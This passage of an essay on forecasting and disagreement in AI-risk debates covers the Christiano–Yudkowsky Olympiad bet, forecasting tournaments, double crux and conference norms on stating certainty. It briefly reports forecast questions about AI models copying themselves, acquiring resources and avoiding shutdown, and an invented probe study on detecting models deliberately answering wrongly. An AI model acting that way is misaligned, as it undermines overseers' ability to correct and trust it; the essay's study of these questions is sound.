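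### The Olympiad forecasts

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how abruptly AI will progress. In late 2021 they looked for a near-term question on which they disagreed, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six hard problems for school students. Christiano (2022) published their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* so that readers could hold both men to them.

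Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would be able to win gold at one or more of the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. He had started below 4% but raised his estimate after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem of the year. He considered gold more likely because a contestant can sometimes win it by solving only four problems, and an AI with four years of attempts might get an easy set. Yudkowsky had given at least 16% for gold, which Christiano treated as exactly 16% after emailing him.

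Christiano also calculated in advance how much each outcome should count in either man's favour. If an AI won gold, the likelihood ratio would favour Yudkowsky by 16 to 8, or two to one, which Christiano called one bit of credit (a bit is a factor of two). If no AI won, the ratio would favour Christiano by 92 to 84, or about an eighth of a bit. He first suggested that readers should weight the two men's opinions accordingly. A commenter thought that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be far too much when neither man had studied the question closely, and Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He also wrote down how he would change his own views if an AI won gold, including raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%.

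In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

Whether this settled the question depended on the wording. Yudkowsky had once spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Christiano had meant an AI built before the Olympiad took place, and had already pointed out the difference on the Manifold prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. After OpenAI's announcement, one reader of Christiano's post thought the result didn't yet meet the terms of the bet but came close to a win for Yudkowsky, and noted that the market's price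 had jumped to 93%. Another thought it did meet the "technical capability" wording. The Forecasting Research Institute, which had asked about an Olympiad gold in its own tournament, counted gold-level performance as achieved. Yudkowsky's forecast was clearly the better one on the underlying question of whether AI could do this by 2025.

Yudkowsky's forecast was more accurate than Christiano's but still poor, since he thought it 84% likely that the event wouldn't happen. If the event is counted as having happened, his Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

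This outcome also can't show whether either man is well calibrated. Events that a perfectly calibrated person puts at 8% should happen about one time in twelve, and this could have been one of those times. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts. If Christiano gave 8% to each of a hundred unrelated claims, about eight should come true, and anywhere from five to eleven would be ordinary luck. Sixteen would suggest that his probabilities were too low. A hundred forecasts about AI progress might not be enough, because they are related, and faster progress than expected would make many of them wrong together.

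### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants debated each other in stages, and the organisers rewarded both persuasive reasoning and accuracy. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

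Both groups underestimated AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard language model tests and at the Olympiad.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
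| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the likelihood ratio would be about 65 to one in the experts' favour. They aren't independent, because better language models would raise all four at once, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker and may be little stronger than the evidence from a single question.

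Christiano's 8% also looks better beside these figures. He lost to Yudkowsky, but he gave an Olympiad gold about the same chance as the tournament's experts did and over three times the chance the superforecasters did. He also wrote his forecast months earlier. The comparison is rough because the questions may have differed in detail.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

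The participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions favoured such rules because they concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but the evidence that it beat the no-change rule was weak, and it didn't beat the trend rule.

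The organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views of long-term risk to trust, but so far the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various existential risks have all been close to zero. A reader therefore can't justify accepting Kokotajlo's 65% over Garfinkel's 0.4% on the grounds that people with similar views did better in this tournament. More questions resolve in 2030 and may be more informative because they cover a longer period.

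### Are the numbers falsely precise?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about AI policy, argue that governments should ignore probabilities of extinction from AI. They think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to cite the frequency of similar events, as a car insurer does, but no past event is much like losing control of a superintelligent AI. The second is to calculate from a trusted theory. Astronomers can work out how often large asteroids strike from how often small ones do, but nobody has such a theory of how technology and politics will develop. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement, backed by a record of past success.

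Some people think judgement about the risk of extinction from AI is unreliable, because participants in the persuasion tournament still gave very different answers after months of debate. The middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of this happening by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The median superforecaster's estimate was 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record wouldn't help much either, because it is little evidence of how well a forecaster handles very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other does the same but never goes below 1%, and so may report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%. Their forecasts differ only on the one event in a hundred whose true probability is under 1%, and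 the Brier score barely penalizes errors that small. Their average scores differ by less than 0.000001, while chance changes the score on each forecast by far more. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart by Brier score, or a hundred million by the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily.

These enormous numbers depend on their assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answer the same ones, they share the same luck, and most of it cancels. With the other assumptions unchanged, about a hundred thousand shared questions would be enough under either rule, or about a thousand if every event had a true probability below 1%. We would expect about five of a thousand such events to happen, whereas the cautious forecaster's numbers imply ten. A group of forecasters could run this test,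 but it wouldn't answer the objection that skill with a thousand unlikely earthquakes and bankruptcies may not carry over to AI. That objection seems to be the stronger part of the argument.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to go into AI safety or take up forecasting, and then mostly hear from others who worry. Carlsmith had said much the same about his own circle. People can also interpret the same number differently. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she gave a 15% chance of AI catastrophe and thought this made her an optimist, which bewildered experts. The journalist Ezra Klein has warned that a percentage at the top of an aggressive forum-style essay may make readers trust the author more, when it should make them careful.

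The usual defence of stated probabilities is that words conceal disagreement. The intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to common phrases for likelihood, and their answers varied widely. Carlsmith thought that using a phrase like "significant risk" instead of a number would make it harder for others to see what he believed and argue with it. Without numbers, he and Lifland could both have called the risk significant, and nobody would have noticed that one thought it six times as likely as the other.

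Critics of stated probabilities also make claims about likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented under their essay that it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Their claim is harder to check without a number, but they still need some idea of how large the risk is with and without the restrictions.

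The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of extinction as an academic exercise, and they approve of forecasting nearer events such as AI's effects on jobs. They ask forecasters to publish their evidence and reasoning, which Carlsmith did at length. Their case is strongest against a survey average presented alone, because a minister who sees "5%" can't tell whether it came from a model or a gut feeling. It is weaker against a table like the one above, which mainly shows what people are arguing about and can do so even if the numbers are inaccurate, as long as each person reports their own view honestly.

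### How well calibrated are forum authors?

The people scored in the tournament had agreed to forecast under set rules. Metaculus, a forecasting website with many users interested in AI, analysed all its AI questions and found that its combined forecasts robustly beat naive baselines. Some of these forecasters probably also write on LessWrong, but neither study scored the probabilities that authors state in their posts.

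A lone author would probably do worse than either. Metaculus combines many people's forecasts, and combining forecasts helped most in the tournament. An author writing a post usually works alone, chooses which claims get a number, and may never return to check them. They can also word a claim so loosely that it never clearly fails. Christiano took more care than most authors, but readers still disagreed about whether the 2025 result met his terms.

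To measure authors' calibration, someone would have to collect dated credences from posts, have people who don't know the authors judge the outcomes, and group the claims by stated probability. They would need to include posts that turned out badly and that nobody now links to. Such a study would suit claims that a replication could settle within months, such as the invented post's 90% credence that another team rerunning the code would land within three points. Carlsmith's total could not be scored until 2070, and might never be scored if the catastrophe happened.

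## Does looking for cruxes resolve disagreements?

Carlsmith's table shows where people disagree about AI risk, but not what would bring their views closer together. Forum authors often try to show this by naming their cruxes, the beliefs on which their view depends. Suppose a teacher favours school uniforms because she thinks they prevent bullying, and would change her mind if she learned that they don't. Whether uniforms prevent bullying is then her crux. If a colleague opposes uniforms but would support them if he learned that they do prevent bullying, the two share a double crux. They can then look up the research on bullying instead of arguing about uniforms.

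### How double crux works

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, turned this idea into a method. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook, starts from the observation that people who argue usually want to win. This gives them a motive to hide which of their reasons matter. Someone might bury their crux in a list of eleven supporting points and hope that the other person wastes time on the rest. If both people want the truth, they can save each other the trouble, because each knows best what their own view rests on. The method has five steps:

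1. Find a disagreement. It can be a difference of confidence, such as 60% against 90%.
2. Make it concrete by defining terms and choosing a specific case, preferably about what to do. It is easier to discuss whether you should have said hello to Steve yesterday than whether you should be more outgoing.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each person can list their own cruxes and compare, or they can search together by saying what would make them stop believing something.
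4. Imagine the crux turning out each way, and notice any reluctance to change your mind as promised.
5. Repeat, since a promising crux often rests on a deeper one.

For Sabien, the two people succeed when they accept the same if-then statement, for example that schools should have uniforms if uniforms prevent bullying and shouldn't otherwise. They may still disagree about uniforms because they disagree about whether uniforms prevent bullying, but research can address that.

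Sabien labeled the chapter's epistemic status "Preliminary/tentative" and wrote that the method had not yet been formally studied. A reader who had tried it with several other people described one way it can go wrong. Their discussion was like debating whether a surgeon was operating correctly when none of them knew any medicine. They searched one another's beliefs for a crux when they should have consulted a textbook.

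### Being a crux is a matter of degree

The teacher's crux is all or nothing, but cruxes rarely are when people hold credences. In the following invented example, A and B disagree about two claims. X is the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and C is the claim that more capable models are more likely to hide their abilities from testers.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in C | 80% | 10% | |
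| Credence in X if C is true | 45% | 32% | 13 points |
| Credence in X if C is false | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
| Credence in X now | 40% | 5% | 35 points |

Each person's current credence in X is the average of what it would be if C were true and if C were false, weighted by how likely they think each case is. For A this is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.40, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.32 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.05.

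Settling C would cut the gap between A and B from 35 points to 13 or 18, but neither would change sides. If C is true, B's credence in X rises more than sixfold, but B still thinks X unlikely. If C is false, A's credence halves but is still ten times B's. On an all-or-nothing definition, C isn't a crux for either of them, although it accounts for about half of their disagreement or more. The remaining 13 or 18 points must come from something else, which they would have to search for separately.

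### The case against double crux

In *Contra double crux*, Lewis (2017) argued that disagreements like the one about uniforms are the exception. On a hard question, a careful person's view usually rests on many considerations, none of which decides it alone. If Lewis came to think that the existence of evil was no argument against God, he would expect to remain fairly sceptical that God exists. A believer who came to think the argument was good might still believe for other reasons. If few beliefs have a crux, even fewer disagreements have one that both sides share.

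One person's crux may also matter little to the other. Lewis had a bet with the researcher Carl Shulman about whether MIRI was doing good work. Lewis expected to change his mind substantially if he lost, but saw no reason why Shulman should do the same. People also often agree about which view a piece of evidence favours and disagree only about how much it should count.

Lewis therefore thought that "crux" added nothing useful to "strong consideration", and that the forum already had too much jargon. He preferred a method he had seen able philosophers use, in which each person names the considerations that most affect their credence. They start with the consideration most likely to change someone's mind and move on when the next looks more fruitful. They don't expect to settle the whole question, and they stop if reading a book would be a better use of their time. Lewis also suggested that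 people who find a crux should worry that they may be giving one point too much weight.

He also proposed a way to check whether people's cruxes are real. If someone wouldn't believe B without C, they shouldn't consider B more probable than C. For example, someone who is 90% sure that a tax rise would be bad but only 60% sure that it would cause a recession can't consistently call the recession their crux. Lewis offered five-to-one odds that more than a quarter of the cruxes named by people trained in the method would break this rule.

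The rule applies only to cruxes in the strictest sense, though. Suppose someone is 60% sure of C and would give B 95% if C were true and 40% if it were false. Their credence in B is 73%, which breaks the rule. But if they learned that C was false, they would go from believing B to doubting it, so most people would call C a crux. Lewis could therefore have won his bet without showing that the cruxes people name are unimportant.

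Lewis's complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Most reports that double crux worked came from CFAR's instructors, who were judging their own method, and from participants, many of whom had paid a lot to attend. Lewis compared them to a chiropractor who says he really sees his treatment work. He wanted randomised trials with outcomes that an outsider could measure, and offered three-to-one odds that CFAR would publish nothing in a peer-reviewed psychology journal or conference within two years.

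### What the defenders replied

The CFAR instructor who had recently done the most work on double crux knew that it was hard to use and was not convinced that it was the best method for resolving disagreements. This instructor had seen it resolve some disagreements completely, but most of the cases that came to mind were between CFAR staff. The greatest benefit of teaching it was probably the word "crux" itself, because people who have a word for what would change their mind can ask each other about it.

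The same instructor disagreed with Lewis about how common cruxes are. A person has many reasons to think falling objects accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, including textbooks and school experiments. All of these reasons become irrelevant if that person learns they are on the Moon. Real disagreements often have this form, because each side takes something for granted that the other doesn't. For instance, two people arguing about open borders discovered that one of them expected the policy to bring in almost the same number of immigrants as existing US policy. They settled the point with published statistics and a rough calculation.

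This is a good answer when people haven't yet noticed that their assumptions differ. It seems weaker for long-running debates such as the one about AI risk, whose participants have had years to notice.

Another instructor agreed that people had argued well long before double crux existed. But they said that telling participants directly to be curious and collaborative hadn't produced the desired results, whereas asking them to search for a shared crux somehow had. If so, the method could be useful even if its theory is wrong. A trial could test this by teaching double crux to half of a group and general principles of good discussion to the other half. The instructor wanted such a trial, but CFAR had only tried it informally.

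CFAR surveyed participants at its workshops after pairs had spent about 20 minutes trying to double crux a real disagreement. Of the 124 people who answered the three questions, 49% said they had found a double crux. Those who had found one rated the value of the conversation at 8.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, while the others rated it at 7.6.

These figures fit Lewis's explanation at least as well as CFAR's. Those who found no double crux valued the conversation nearly as much, so most of the benefit may have come from talking carefully with someone who disagreed. The survey also had no question about whether participants had changed their minds or become more accurate.

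*Musings on Double Crux (and “Productive Disagreement”)*, a post by a sympathiser, observed that the method hadn't spread beyond circles close to CFAR, where people mostly learned it by word of mouth. One critic found this unsurprising, since there were no clear public examples of anyone using it.

### The MIRI conversations

One well-known attempt to find the source of disagreements among alignment researchers was a series of long online conversations between Yudkowsky and other researchers, including Christiano and Richard Ngo. MIRI published the transcripts in late 2021. The participants argued about how hard alignment would be and how abruptly AI would progress. They looked for underlying disagreements and for events they would forecast differently, though these weren't formal double crux sessions.

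The clearest result of the dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano was their pair of Olympiad forecasts. Christiano raised his while preparing it, but because of what he had looked up, not because Yudkowsky had talked him out of his general view of AI progress. Nobody systematically measured the participants' credences before and after the conversation, so it is hard to say how far their wider views moved.

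### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more informative test in April and May 2023. Sceptics and worried experts had failed to persuade each other in its earlier tournament, and some readers blamed this on too little discussion or on experts who couldn't make the case for AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the new test, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly and gave them much more time. *Risk Analysis* later published the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

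The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. The organisers found them partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and expected each to put the chance above 10%. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material and debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, they also had a call with someone from the other side, in which each tried to summarise the other's view before they looked for cruxes together.

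The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The discussions contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments or the public were taking AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and they could have seen the reaction to it outside the study.

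Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. In a final survey, each side's summary of the other's best arguments largely matched what the other side had written, though some participants still complained that their opponents misunderstood them.

### How good was the best crux?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them events that might happen by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave their probability of the event and their probability of catastrophe if it happened. The organisers used these to work out each participant's probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. They could then calculate how much they should expect each question to narrow the gap within each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

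If two people disagree about how likely the event is, the calculation needs a compromise probability. Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean of the two people's odds. In the invented example, A's odds on C are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, which gives a compromise probability of 40%. The expected gap after settling C is then 0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 18 = 16 points, down from 35, a reduction of just over half.

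The best real crux did far worse. It concerned METR, then called ARC Evals, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Participants forecast whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation "in the wild". The median pair on this question were a sceptic, alias Blake, and a concerned participant, alias Yael.

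| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |

A "yes" would drive them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would come closer only after a "no", and almost entirely because Yael would worry less. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the question would close 5.35% of the pair's gap, taking it from 22.7 points to 21.48. (Averaging the two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7 points, or 4.5%. Their measure uses a logarithmic scale, which probably explains the difference.)

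Blake's view was unusually hard to change. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a "yes", a tenfold increase, but gave a "yes" only a 1% chance. This follows partly from arithmetic, because a present credence has to equal the average of the credences one might hold later, so someone at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1%. Even if they did reach 1%, the gap of more than twenty percentage points would narrow by less than one. A figure like 5.35% therefore understates how much a "yes" would matter to the sceptics, though it fairly reflects how much they expected to learn.

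The wording was also open to interpretation. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024) announced the report on LessWrong, where a reader asked what counted as avoiding deactivation. It is much easier for a system to start a new copy of itself when someone switches one off than to break into secure computing centres.

As Lewis would have predicted, the two sides' cruxes hardly overlapped. Both groups gave a 5% chance that someone would find a theoretical solution to alignment accepted by most people who had studied it carefully. Finding one would cut the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to 2% but leave the median sceptic's at 0.1%. The sceptics cared more about whether a technology capable of killing everyone was likely to exist, or whether an AI had swung an election by itself.

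Each side's most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For the median pair, this question would widen the gap by about a tenth, because the researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and the concerned participant would then be more worried than before. Such a crux is not much use in an argument, because it depends on other people's opinions without showing what would change them.

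The discussions did more to locate the disagreement than to reduce it. Both sides thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important mental work. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance to a group of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Someone who had seen only the 0.1% and 25% estimates might have assumed that the sceptics thought AI was harmless. The groups differed more on timing. The concerned group's median year for AI having displaced humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

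The study was a harder test than most double crux conversations because the cruxes had to be events that would either happen or not within seven years. This ruled out purely theoretical cruxes and any that would be resolved only in later decades. Participants also considered one event at a time, so several surprises together might move them more than the figures suggest. The organisers had picked these 22 people because they disagreed so strongly. Two researchers who disagree less and are arguing about which experiment to run next could well do better.

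### How often do authors state their cruxes?

Nobody has counted how many forum posts name a crux. The nearest thing to a count is the *Forum Post Cruxes and Pivotal Questions Explorer*, a searchable table from The Unjournal, which arranges public evaluations of research. It covers about 39 posts from LessWrong and the EA Forum between April 2024 and April 2026. In each, the author states a crux, says what would change their mind, or raises an open question that a decision depends on.

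The table's makers say that they spent an hour or two on it with AI assistance, that its coverage is patchy, and that it leans towards AI safety, AI welfare and the choice of causes to support. The Unjournal describes the table as manually curated, with people reviewing each new entry, but reviewing entries doesn't add the posts that nobody found. So finding 39 posts in two years doesn't mean that the practice is rare, and the table can't show whether it is growing. The table also has no column for whether anyone later settled the question or the author changed their mind.

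### What a paper offers instead

Researchers seldom state in conference papers what would change their minds. In a good experimental paper, they instead state a hypothesis that the experiment could refute. In the invented probe study, for example, running the missing control could refute the hypothesis that the probe detects an intention to answer wrongly, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Readers could use the result without first agreeing on a crux.

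Scientists who disagree can also plan such an experiment together. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, define adversarial collaboration as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. This is much like double crux with an experiment added. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same term for its study, but its participants made forecasts rather than running experiments.

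Finding a test that matters equally to both sides is difficult here too. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* comes from an adversarial collaboration between supporters of rival theories of consciousness. The theories are meant to explain different things, so an experiment may test one of them directly while supporters of the others can make predictions only by adding assumptions, and have little confidence in those predictions. Requiring a prediction from every theory can also push the researchers towards side issues.

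*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, asking whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some of the last group had learned the conditions under which each side's prediction held, which is useful even if nobody switched sides. One respondent rejected the question, writing that "Scientists’ priors are not relevant for science!" Like CFAR's survey, this one relies on participants' own accounts.

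A paper can also test a hypothesis well without changing anyone's wider view. In its study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different domains independently developing subgoals that would help with almost any goal, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. Alignment researchers might well submit such results to a conference. Yet the median participant on each side would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. One participant thought such examples would be easy to produce, and another said everything depended on who judged them. Both sides thought the underlying idea was important, and they would have changed their estimates if METR had found similar abilities in leading models. A researcher could avoid spending a year on the less persuasive experiment by first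 asking a few sceptics which result would change their estimates.

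## What do machine-learning venues ask authors to say about certainty?

NeurIPS asks authors to discuss a paper's limitations and to put error bars on its measurements. But none of the three big conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, asks authors how likely they think the paper's main claim is to be true. ICML does ask reviewers how sure they are of their reviews. This paragraph is based on the 2026 rules of NeurIPS and ICML, and on ICLR's 2026 reviewer guide and 2027 author guidelines.

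### What reviewers look for

ICML reviewers rate each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality. Soundness covers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether the authors are honest about weaknesses. Significance covers whether the problem matters and whether others are likely to build on the work. Originality means new insight, which needn't involve a new method. ICML reminds reviewers to judge soundness and impact separately, since a paper with a modest contribution can still be perfectly sound.

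The overall recommendation, which runs from 1 to 6, combines the two. To earn a 5 ("accept"), a paper needs a high impact on at least one area of AI or a moderate-to-high impact on several. A 4 ("weak accept") is for solid work whose weaknesses limit its impact, and reviewers are supposed to use it sparingly. A careful paper with a small result can therefore get full marks for soundness and still be rejected.

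NeurIPS uses nearly the same criteria. In 2026 it also lets authors state their type of contribution, and it sets a high bar of significance and originality for two types, negative results and concept papers. A negative result has to contradict something people widely believe, so a failed experiment isn't enough by itself. If an alignment team finds that a method for supervising AI systems doesn't help, they have a strong NeurIPS paper only if people expected it to help and the team can say something about why it didn't. On the forum, they could simply report that they tried it. A concept paper's idea may be too big for one paper to validate, but it still needs strong support. NeurIPS expects partly supported ideas to go to workshops.

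ICLR asks reviewers what problem the paper tackles, whether the approach is well motivated, whether the paper supports its claims, and how significant the work is. It tells them not to reject a paper just because it doesn't beat the best existing results. In a blog post on its 2027 policies, ICLR reduces these criteria to correctness and significance, and describes a significant finding as "new, unexpected, and important". The organisers call correctness mostly objective and significance entirely subjective.

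When reviewers prefer unexpected findings, they can reduce the share of published claims that are true. Suppose two teams each get a result that is ten times as likely if their claim is true as if it is false. If the first team's claim had a 50% chance of being true beforehand and the second's had a 10% chance, the chances are now 91% and 53%. A reviewer could reasonably rate the two papers equal on correctness and prefer the second for its significance, although its claim is barely more likely to be true than false. The second team could warn readers by stating a credence, but no conference asks them to.

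### What authors have to declare

NeurIPS (2021) introduced a checklist for authors after consulting dozens of researchers, and borrowed some of its wording from an earlier reproducibility checklist. The 2026 version has 16 questions, which authors answer with yes, no or n/a. NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without the checklist and publishes the answers with accepted papers. Authors can answer "no" if they have a good reason, such as error bars needing too much computing power.

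NeurIPS asks authors whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect what the paper contributes, including how far the results can be expected to generalise. Authors may mention larger goals as motivation if they make clear that they haven't reached them. NeurIPS also encourages a separate limitations section covering the paper's strong assumptions, what would happen if these were false, and whether the authors tested the method on only a few datasets or in only a few runs. It acknowledges that authors may fear giving reviewers a reason to reject the paper, but says that reviewers are told not to penalise honesty and that the outcome may be worse if reviewers discover a limitation the authors left out.

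The invented probe study could answer "yes" to both questions if it said that all three models had been told to fail and that the probe might not work on a model that learned to fail in training. Readers would then know about the doubt but not how serious it was. An author who thought the probe had a 30% chance of working on such a model could write the same limitations section and give the same answers as one who thought it had a 90% chance.

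In a less prominent question, NeurIPS asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments did, for instance on preliminary or failed experiments that they left out. A reader could learn from this that a neat result came after many attempts. But a total in processor hours doesn't show what the team tried or why it failed, which a forum author might mention in a sentence.

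The other two conferences ask for less. ICML asks reviewers to judge whether authors discussed limitations adequately, and says that authors should be rewarded for being open about them. ICLR requires a statement on the use of AI and recommends statements on ethics and reproducibility, but its guidelines don't mention a limitations section. The statements don't count towards the nine-page limit for the main text, but a limitations section presumably would, leaving less room for results.

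Unusually, ICML requires position papers to include a section called "Alternative Views" that answers at least one credible opposing position. This resembles the forum habit of naming the best objections, although authors needn't say what would change their minds. ICML also asks that the title state the position, and gives the joke example "Psychic Quantum Atelic Learning is a Waste of GPUs". An author who was 60% sure of a position would have to state it in the title as flatly as one who was certain, and could express the doubt only in the text.

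### An error bar is not a credence

An error bar shows how much a measurement varies when some particular thing changes, such as the random numbers used to start training. NeurIPS asks authors to say what that thing is, how they calculated the bar, and whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error. The difference matters for the invented abstract, which reported 91% accuracy "±1.2 over ten training runs". If 1.2 is the standard deviation, then individual runs typically landed within a point or so of 91%, and the standard error of the average is

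1.2 / √10 ≈ 0.4 points

If 1.2 is the standard error, individual runs varied by about 3.8 points, so the result of training a single probe would be less predictable.

The team could make the standard error as small as they liked by training more probes. With a thousand runs and a standard deviation of 1.2, it would be about 0.04 points. But they still wouldn't know whether the probe had detected an intention to answer wrongly or just the instruction in the prompt, because every run used models that had been told to fail.

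The claim that matters most to alignment researchers is that the probe would work on a model that had learned to fail in training. Suppose the author is 95% sure that the accuracy figure is about right. If it is, the author gives a 50% chance that the probe detects intention, and if it does, a 60% chance that it also works on the other kind of model. Ignoring any other way the claim could be true, the author's credence in it is

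0.95 × 0.50 × 0.60 ≈ 0.29

This is close to the 30% in the invented post. Error bars apply only to the first of these numbers. Even if the team measured the accuracy perfectly, the credence would rise only from 28.5% to 30%.

A 95% confidence interval is just as easy to misread. It is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples if the method's assumptions held. It doesn't mean that the paper's thesis has a 95% chance of being right, and it doesn't account for bugs in the code.

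Many machine-learning papers can convey most of their doubt with good error bars. If a team claims only that its method beats an older one on five named benchmarks, the measurement is most of the claim. Alignment papers more often use a measurement on today's models to argue about something nobody has measured, such as how future models will behave. Error bars are least informative for these arguments, and a stated credence would be most useful.

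### The confidence score

Every ICML reviewer has to give a confidence score. The scale in the ICML instructions works as follows.

| Score | How sure the reviewer is | What the reviewer may have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Absolutely certain | Knows the related work very well and checked the details carefully |
| 4 | Confident but not certain | Unlikely to have misunderstood part of the paper or to be unfamiliar with related work |
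| 3 | Fairly confident | May have misunderstood parts, and didn't check the mathematics carefully |
| 2 | Willing to defend the review | Quite likely misunderstood central parts |
| 1 | Making an educated guess | Works in another area, or found the paper hard to follow |

NeurIPS also asks for a confidence score from reviewers in its competition track, where researchers propose contests.

Like many epistemic status notes, the scale conflates how sure someone is with what they did to become sure. An expert who is certain that a paper's central idea is wrong but hasn't checked its equations doesn't fit any row. The scores also can't be tested the way probabilities can, because a 4 doesn't correspond to any probability and no later event would show that it should have been a 3.

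A reviewer's confidence score helps an area chair who has one enthusiastic review and one hostile one, because the chair can give less weight to a reviewer who admits to guessing. But the score reflects confidence in the review, not in the paper's thesis. A reviewer can be certain that a paper deserves a 4 out of 6 while having no firm opinion on whether its main claim is true.

Authors usually know much more about their experiments than reviewers do, including which results surprised them, which runs they threw away and which part of the code they trust least. A conference could easily ask them for a similar score, but they might give themselves fives because they want their papers accepted.

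### Why bold claims pay

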